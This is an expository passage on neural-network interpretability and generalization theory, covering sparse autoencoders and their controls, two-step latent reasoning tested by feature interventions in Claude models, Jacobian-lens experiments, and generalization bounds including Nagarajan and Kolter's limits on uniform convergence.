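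Suppose a layer with two units represents three features as directions: legal language as (1, 0), DNA sequences as (−0.5, 0.87), and poetry as (−0.5, −0.87). A text in which the DNA feature has strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The first unit is positive for legal language and negative for the other two topics, and the second is positive for DNA and negative for poetry, so neither unit represents a single concept. Anyone who knows the three directions can still identify the topic from the two activations.

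### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions when nobody knows them. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list z of non-negative numbers, called latents, by taking weighted sums and replacing negative results with zero. Its decoder then adds up one learned direction d_j for each latent, in proportion to the latent's value, to produce an approximation x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m. (Both steps usually include constant offsets as well.) Training minimizes the average of

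‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are used, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above, and its encoder multiplies the activations by each direction. For the DNA text, the products are −1, 2 and −1, so the latents are (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original (−1, 1.73) up to rounding. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The latents (1, 3, 1) would also reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the three directions add up to zero, but the loss would be 0.5. The penalty therefore favors the description with a single topic. It also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths a little, since a value of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 2.

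The method has trouble in this example when a text contains both legal language and DNA. If each has strength 1, this encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right topics but at half their strength.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Many newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have another language model do so. Early work on small transformers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others.

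### Controls for sparse autoencoders

The training objective rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations, but it does not directly reward finding the features that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common ones.

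They then trained dictionaries on real language models while holding parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's output, compared with 0.72. One constraint kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, so a direction can move a long way toward a real feature. Even so, the results show that high scores do not prove that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

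Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers and then trained sparse autoencoders on these models. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict where in a text the latent was active. In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The explanations worked no better than chance when each token had a new random vector every time it occurred.

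This strongly supports the observer explanation. A random network still responds to the same word in roughly the same way each time, so a dictionary can learn an easily named latent for that word. But Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers were less tied to single tokens, while in random networks they did not become more abstract with depth. Training therefore does produce abstract features, although interpretability scores do not reflect the difference.

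Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on the same network and text, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms of words and individually have little effect, but those from different runs often lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. For instance, if a group of related properties fills a plane, two runs may learn different pairs of axes for that same plane.

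### The unstated step in a two-step question

Researchers have asked whether language models answer two-step questions in two steps. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts about "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" and looked for signs that the model first identified the singer as Stevie Wonder. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that earlier studies found models struggled with such questions when they could not write out the steps. Redwood Research reports that recent models can answer two-step and three-step questions without writing out the steps, and that they do better on two-step questions when the prompt repeats the problem or includes filler tokens.

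A correct answer does not show that the model used the intermediate step, because the model may have memorized the whole combination. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this step in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They traced the computation with a method described in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method builds a replacement model that uses sparse features in place of the original units, then graphs how the active features influence each other and the output. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

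In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both paths led to features that promote saying "Austin". A shorter path bypassed Texas, so the two-step route was only part of the computation.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Using California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

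This experiment provides stronger evidence than ablation. Damaging the network could easily stop it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it answer with the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The model has a variable for the state, and later layers use it to find the capital.

The same study found a less obvious intermediate concept in poetry. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break. Changing these features altered the line's final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

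Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that such steps can occur in a large language model, but not how often they do.

### Interventions with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps on more prompts, with a method that needs no learned dictionary. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change it at the last layer. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the lens is the average

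J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix W_U, which turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is roughly the one that makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later, averaged over many contexts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that these directions come from the model's own computation. A probe, by contrast, learns to find whatever its designers ask for.

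Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the output. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step prompts, exchanging the intermediate concept for a randomly chosen one from the same category produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This exchange took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answer itself, so the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the spider direction worked only because it partly encoded the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

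The same variable can also help answer several kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to fit China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. We would expect this reuse from the task-demand explanation, but it does not prove that the variable formed because of it.

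To check whether the lens directions matter more than others, the researchers found each intermediate concept independently of the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each average into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the lens directions in later layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected this way can account for any share of the variance, however small. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders because they are trained to optimize reconstruction, and a small but influential direction contributes little to it.

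A concept can also be readable from a model's activations when the model isn't using that representation for the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all four tasks, so a probe would have found it every time. The model must have relied on other representations of the language for the last two tasks.

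The lens also misses information. When the model had to break lines at a consistent width, it did so correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lens and exchanging numbers had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared and changing them changed its answer. Failing to read a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### Chess concepts

Language models train on human-written text, so they may learn human concepts from it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, that linear probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

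This makes it unlikely that people supplied the concepts through the training data. The rules of chess make some properties of a position useful for winning, whoever is playing. However, some chess concepts are so easy to compute that a linear probe could calculate them from a plain encoding of the board, without using the network. Material balance, for example, is just a weighted count of the pieces. For harder concepts, a successful probe is better evidence about what the network represents, but it doesn't show whether the network uses those representations to choose moves. Testing that would take an intervention like the exchange of "spider" and "ant", such as making the network represent a threat that isn't on the board and checking whether it defends against it.

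The difference between trained and random networks is clearer for chess than for text. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained transformers than with random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs because particular words are rare and usually correspond to a meaning, so text already has the sparse structure that these autoencoders are designed to find. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare and does not correspond to a single symbol in the input. The observer explanation therefore seems less likely to account for chess concepts than for features that correspond to single words.

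### Depth and semantic content

In the Claude models, meaningful words appear in the Jacobian lens from about 38% of the network's depth to about 92%. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next token. These boundaries could be artifacts of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test without it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions. From about 38% of the depth onward, they were close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply between the two as the proportions changed.

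Within the middle layers, intermediate results can appear in the order they are calculated. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

In image networks, this pattern depends on the output. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) examined, without using labels or a list of concepts, how images cluster in each layer. In ResNet152, a convolutional classifier, the clustering changed mostly near the output. At layer 97, the images formed two clusters, animals and objects, and clusters for the final classes emerged only around layer 140. The change was more gradual in a vision transformer. In image GPT, a generative model trained on images without labels, images of the same class were neighbors in the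 middle of the network.

So semantic content is greatest near the output when the network outputs a category, and in the middle layers when it outputs pixels or tokens. The kitchen generator fits this pattern, since its object units were mostly in the middle layers. However, clusters show only that the information is present, and these networks differ in architecture as well as task.

### The time course during pre-training

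Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers can study it with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries for the same model have many different features, which makes it difficult to compare dictionaries from different checkpoints.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several checkpoints with one shared dictionary. Each feature has a single activation value but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. If an early checkpoint lacks the feature, the feature's vector for that checkpoint can shrink to almost zero.

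They tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching off a feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided this effect by the feature's total across all checkpoints. For a feature that represents nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", the checkpoint at 1 billion training tokens had 0% of the total effect, the one at 4 billion had 18%, and the one at 286 billion had 82%. The measure therefore tracks the model's use of a feature and not only the feature's presence, but it does not show the absolute size of the effect.

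Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model learned some irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, before it learned to handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. Many features from the early checkpoints responded to word fragments, such as "-ans" or "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion it had one for prepositions.

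The rise looks abrupt on a linear scale but much less so on a logarithmic one. It took up less than 2% of the training that Bayazit and colleagues followed, but the number of tokens grew about thirtyfold during that time. Accuracy can also exaggerate suddenness, since it changes only when the correct verb overtakes the wrong one. The crosscoders compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, so they can show that a feature appeared between two checkpoints but not how quickly. In OLMo-1B, activations kept changing until 3 trillion tokens, long after accuracy had mostly leveled off at 33 billion.

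Number features give a clearer case of gradual learning. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) measured periodic features, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and can therefore encode properties such as whether a number is even. Both the strength of these features and the accuracy of probes for them rose smoothly from the start of language pre-training. But in networks trained only on modular arithmetic, similar structure appears abruptly after a long period of memorization. *Convergent Evolution* attributes the difference to the data, because a language model is continually trained on new text and does not memorize a fixed set of examples.

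*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that directions separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also strengthened during training. The layer where they were clearest depended on the grammatical rule, and the contrast soon spread over more than one direction. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) disagrees with this gradual picture and describes how sparse-autoencoder features emerge as a "structured lottery". The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since a set of directions can strengthen smoothly while a sparse autoencoder suddenly begins to assign one of them its own latent.

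The order of learning also depends on which part of the network researchers examine. Doimo found that ResNet152 separated animals from objects before it separated individual classes. In the language models, Bayazit and colleagues found that features for specific word fragments came before more abstract ones. But Doimo examined the network's output during training, while Bayazit and colleagues examined a middle layer, so both orders could occur in the same network.

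Two studies together suggest that a concept's depth in a network can also change after it forms, though they measured different things. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) compared early and final checkpoints of seven language models. With two of its three methods of selecting concepts, the concepts' effect on behavior shifted toward later layers in at least six of the models. In the image network that Fel and colleagues studied, the most important features became readable at earlier layers.

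### The reach of the observer explanation

The observer explanation accounts well for high interpretability scores, since dictionaries for random networks can get them too, and for why no single dictionary should count as the list of concepts in a network. But it cannot explain why replacing Texas with California produces Sacramento, or why replacing a spider with an ant removes two legs. Those answers depend on what the researchers inserted, so the network must be using the variable. The effects on subject-verb agreement are less direct evidence of use, because Bayazit and colleagues estimated them from gradients. For the chess concepts, image clusters and periodic number features, the evidence shows only that they can be read from the network.

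An exchange can succeed with a direction that is only close to the one the network uses. The constrained dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, for example, were about as good for targeted edits as the trained ones. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence for the variable than for any particular description of it.

The observer explanation also applies to how typical these concepts are. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only return words or parts of words. In the Claude models, those directions explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions would explain. Most sparse-autoencoder features were only weakly related to those directions. These features mainly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, though a linguist could still name some of what they tracked.

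## What generalization proofs establish

Researchers found the airplane unit and the Texas features by examining networks after training. Generalization proofs instead concern the generalization gap. A generalization bound is a theorem that this gap is, with a stated probability, at most a given number. The bound is vacuous if the number is so large that the statement holds for any classifier, such as "error at most 300%".

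The simplest generalization bound takes only a few lines to derive, but it shows which facts about a network such proofs use. Many later bounds refine it.

### A bound for a finite set of classifiers

Suppose we pick one classifier before looking at any data and test it on n independent examples. Let R be its true error rate and R̂ the share of the n examples it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the sample makes the classifier look much better than it is:

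P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Training, however, picks a network because it does well on these very examples, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. The remedy is to demand a guarantee for every candidate at once. Let H be the finite set of classifiers that training could return, and |H| their number. The chance that the sample flatters at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

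P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t for some h in H) ≤ |H| e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H, including the one that training returns, satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound for a single classifier is about half a percentage point, because ln|H| is zero. If every candidate can be described in 10,000 bits, |H| is at most 2^10,000 and the bound is about 0.26, so a network with 2% training error would have a true error of at most 28%. For a network with one million 32-bit weights, the bound is about 15, or 1,500%, which is vacuous because error can never exceed 100%.

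The bound falls below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training image. That is enough to store about 4,500 weights at 32 bits each, far fewer than practical networks have.

We can weight the candidate classifiers unequally by assigning each one a probability P(h) before seeing the data, with the probabilities summing to 1, and replacing ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). If we give higher probability to networks with shorter descriptions, those networks get better bounds, even when the architecture is the same. A network with a million weights can still get a bound of 0.26 if its weights follow a pattern that can be written in 10,000 bits, using a code fixed before training.

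The bound has no term for concepts or for what a layer represents. If two scene classifiers in H have the same training error, they get the same guarantee, even if one has a unit that detects airplanes and the other relies on patches of texture.

### What each family of bounds takes as input

Real networks have so many possible weight settings that a direct count is useless, so most later bounds replace ln|H| with another measure of complexity. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that holds for all candidates at once. Its classical version uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For a network with P weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most on the order of PL log P. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses this result for comparison. Applying the classical version requires only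 the architecture and the number of examples.

Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the candidates can match random plus and minus signs on a given set of inputs. It therefore takes the training inputs into account, although not their labels. It also works for candidates with limited weights, and this leads to bounds that use the weights' size. These bounds usually involve the margin as well, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A typical example, without constants and logarithms, is

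(B d √w / (γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖ × D,

for a network with d layers of w units, inputs of length at most B and a margin of γ on most training examples. ‖W_k‖ is the most that layer k's weight matrix can stretch any vector, and D measures how far training has moved the weights. The formula uses a trained network, but reduces each layer to a few numbers about the size of its weights. Two layers with the same numbers could detect completely different things.

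Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can grow with the size of the training set even as the test error falls. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one image at a time until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With n training images, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds they computed grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many images would cut the test error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds grew because the weights moved further during training and the product of the norms rose. The bounds scaled better with n when the network was trained on larger batches.

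Stability bounds analyze the training procedure by measuring how much the network's predictions change when one training example is replaced with a fresh one. If the predictions hardly change, the network cannot depend much on the chance details of its training set. This approach does not require counting all possible networks. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) uses it.

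PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks. We fix a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and choose a posterior distribution Q afterwards, for instance by adding random noise to the trained weights. The average gap over Q is then at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P, in the same units as ln|H|. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the one for descriptions of different lengths, apart from a small extra term. Compression bounds use that case directly. They require a short description of the network but do not depend on how anyone found it.

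Small changes in training can also greatly alter a measure computed from the trained network while barely affecting the network's performance, as Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argue in their 2025 position paper, *Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Changing the learning rate or switching to another variant of gradient descent can reverse the direction in which a widely used norm changes as the training set grows. They find a common PAC-Bayes measure more robust to such changes, but it doesn't reflect how complex the data are. A measure that changes when the test error doesn't is a poor candidate for explaining the test error, let alone why networks form mid-level concepts.

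### Random labels and the limits of uniform convergence

As Nagarajan and Kolter recount, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a large network that generalizes well from real labels can also fit randomly labeled training data perfectly, essentially by memorizing it. With ten classes, no classifier can get more than about 10% of fresh random labels right, so the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. A bound on this gap that uses only the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for random and real labels, so it must be at least about 0.9 for both.

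Counting bits leads to a similar result. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, and each requires a different network. Describing most of these networks therefore takes about 166,000 bits or more, which exceeds the 144,000 bits at which the finite bound becomes vacuous. A network that fits real labels may need far fewer bits. To separate learning from memorizing, a bound must use some property of the particular network that training found or of the data it trained on.

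Theorists therefore narrowed the set of candidates to the networks that training tends to reach. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even the narrowest such set can fail to give a useful bound. In their simplest example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1, a few signal coordinates, and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32.

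A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the n training examples. Its signal weights become 2nu. Its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label. To see what the classifier does with an input, multiply its output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a correct answer:

| Input | Score from the signal | Score from the noise | Total |
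|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh example | 4 | close to 0 | about 4, correct |
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| A training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The signal contributes 4 to the score, since 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² and ‖u‖² = 1/n. The noise in a new example is nearly at right angles to the noise the classifier has memorized. If D is 10,000n, the new noise's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The classifier therefore has almost no test error.

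But it gets every example wrong in the data set with reversed noise, which was just as likely to occur as the original because reversing the noise does not change its distribution. Uniform convergence requires one collection of data sets, with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, on which every candidate's measured error is close to its true error. The collection can leave out some data sets, but they must be the same ones for all candidates, and each candidate fails on its own reversed data set. Some candidate with a true error below ε will therefore have an error of 100% on a data set in the collection, so the tightest possible uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds for every positive ε and every δ up to 1/4, as long as D is large enough compared with n.

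Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they increased the training set to about 65,000 points. When they then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all of the new points. Its boundary between the classes was roughly right almost everywhere but bent around each training point.

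These are constructed cases, so they show that uniform convergence can fail, but not that it must fail for photographs. The theorem covers bounds that limit the difference in both directions, as existing techniques do, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend the conclusion to PAC-Bayes bounds in their examples. They also acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

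In the linear example, we know that the direction u is the variable responsible for the good predictions, because Nagarajan and Kolter put it there. A classifier that uses only the signal weights has few parameters and a small bound, but the theorem rules out extending that bound to the full classifier. A network can therefore rely on a simple, useful variable even when a whole class of proofs can't certify its error.

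Estimating the error does not require such a proof either. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) describes a method that uses unlabeled data to estimate how well a network generalizes. He calls it remarkably precise, and it uses no complexity measure based on uniform convergence.

### Non-vacuous bounds

Some bounds give useful numbers. Dziugaite and Roy, and later Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, obtained them with PAC-Bayes by adding noise to the weights. If many slightly different weight settings work about equally well, the posterior distribution can be wide, which keeps it closer to the prior. Zhou and colleagues compressed networks instead, as did Lotfi and colleagues. Bazinet and colleagues certified a network by training a simpler stand-in and measuring how often their predictions differed.

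*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects these results and adds new ones that use the network's last hidden layer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small photographs for training, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Data | Bound by | Network the bound covers | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | with noise in its weights | about 2.5% | about 17% |
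| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues | compressed | about 1% | about 46% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues | compressed | about 1% | 11.6% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | with noise in its weights | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | unmodified | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | compressed | not listed | about 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | unmodified | 5.8% | 17.4% |
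| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | unmodified | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | compressed | not listed | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | unmodified | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the networks differ and several bounds apply only to a noisy or compressed version of the network, which can behave differently from the original. When Göring and colleagues added noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 67%. A simple classifier that compared images by their last-layer representations still reached 84% at the same noise level, so the noise had harmed the final layer's use of the representation more than the representation itself.

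Compression bounds now extend to language models. Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds in 2023 for compressed models with nearly a billion weights, and in 2024 for a compressed version of LLaMA2-70B. These bounds are possible because language models train on so much text. At 2 bits each, LLaMA2-70B's 70 billion weights take 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and with a trillion independent examples the finite bound would be about 0.22. The tokens of a text are not independent, so the real proof needs a more careful argument. That proof covers next-token predictions in contexts taken from the training text, which is a narrower claim than good performance on new documents.

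All of this is good evidence that trained networks are much simpler than their number of weights suggests. But researchers find the short description by compressing a network that is already trained. The theorem then uses the description's length and the training error to bound the error on new data, so any other network with an equally short description and the same training error would get the same bound.

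### Bounds that use the network's representations

Some recent bounds depend on what happens inside the network. They could help explain why concepts form if they derived the representations from the data and the training procedure. So for each bound we need to check whether the proof derives the representations or takes them as measurements from a trained network.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) compares the distribution of each layer's representations of training examples with the distribution of its representations of new examples. If the two distributions are similar at some layer, and later layers do not amplify the difference, the network must treat new examples much like training examples. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to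 turn it into the other. It is evaluated at the layer that gives the smallest value, which the paper calls the "generalization funnel layer".

An example from He and colleagues counts against treating the funnel as the place where concepts form. They built a classifier with ten layers, each two units wide, in which every layer but the last rotates and rescales its input. They divided the scaling among the layers in three different ways, which put the funnel at layer 3, layer 5 or layer 7, although the ten layers together always multiplied the input by the same weights.

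He et al. also prove a bound that never gets worse from one layer to the next, which they take as evidence for the benefits of depth. The formula for this bound also takes the distributions of the representations as an input. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, so that no information is lost, the bound is the same at every layer. A network with such layers could turn pixels into objects without changing the bound.

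Li and Xu count directions. Their informal result, without constants and logarithms, is

gap ≲ √((1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) × r_l),

where the sum runs over the layers, d_l is the number of units in layer l, and r_l is the effective dimension of the activations that the layer receives. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary enough to matter. In a fully connected network with hidden layers up to 4,096 units wide, trained on MNIST, the inputs to the last six layers had only between 12 and 22 such directions. Wider networks had a lower total complexity by this measure, while their VC dimension rose steeply. Li and Xu also found that the complexity fell sharply during training after a short initial phase.

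The researchers enter r_l into the formula after training, so the theorem does not predict it. The bound is also still vacuous in their experiments. Their best ResNet on CIFAR-10 had a complexity of about 2.58 million. Dividing that by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, while the real gap was less than 0.06 (6 percentage points). The version they computed also needs the training data to reveal nearly the same important directions as new data would. Li and Xu leave it as an open problem to show when this holds.

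The effective dimension depends on how much the weights of the later layers could amplify each direction, so we also shouldn't read it as a count of concepts. For the input layer, which contains the photographs themselves, it was 384 in a 20-layer ResNet and 0 in a 110-layer one, even though both networks received the same kind of images. The 0 means that no direction passes the threshold after scaling by this amplification. It doesn't mean that the network ignores the photographs.

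Kharel and colleagues use the word "feature" in another sense. For them, the feature vector of an input lists how much the network's output for that input would change if each weight changed slightly. They study regression with a squared error and a penalty of strength λ on large weights. In the linear case, their effective dimension is the sum

Σ (μ_j / (μ_j + λ))²,

where each μ_j measures how strongly these feature vectors vary along one direction. A direction with μ = 9λ adds 0.81 to the sum, while one with μ = λ/9 adds only 0.01. For nonlinear networks, the formula also includes the curvature of the training loss.

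They prove that if one noisy training label changes, the average squared change in the predictions is at most 4σ²/n times the expected effective dimension. For normally distributed noise, σ² is the variance. The inputs stay fixed and only the labels are new, so the result does not directly concern new photographs. It also assumes the solution responds smoothly enough to changes in the labels. In their experiments, scores computed from the effective dimension closely tracked the observed gaps.

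Part of this theory starts from the data. The effective dimension is small if the inputs vary in only a few ways, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, and the feature vectors change slowly as the inputs vary. This supports one step of the data-structure explanation, because simple data can lead to simple learned geometry. But Kharel and colleagues have to assume or measure how the trained feature vectors change, and they do not prove that any unit or direction represents the object's position.

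Göring and colleagues come closest to measuring what a network has learned. They use a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the majority label of the k training images with the most similar representations in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds up how often this classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with a copy trained on only part of the data. The network can make a mistake only if at least one of these happens. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for chance bring the total to the 12.4% in the table.

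This indirect approach does not make the bound tighter. Göring and colleagues already test each copy on images that it did not train on, so they could bound its error directly. Likewise, if a network has 4.3% error on 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error at about 5.5% with 95% confidence. The three rates do help locate a problem. When Göring and colleagues trained networks of different widths, the representation improved steadily with width. The temporary rise in test error at intermediate widths came from disagreement between the nearest-neighbor classifier and the network, which means that the representation was already good there but the final layer did not use it well.

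Göring and colleagues also tried to show that this class geometry causes good generalization. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, with an added penalty when images of the same class had similar representations. The networks still fit nearly all of the training images, but their test accuracy fell toward chance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty applied to every hidden layer and may have damaged more than the geometry of the last one. For example, a unit that responds to a vertical stroke in every picture of a "1" makes the representations of those pictures more similar, so the penalty would discourage that unit too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether test accuracy fell because images of a class were less closely grouped or because the networks lost features that those images share.

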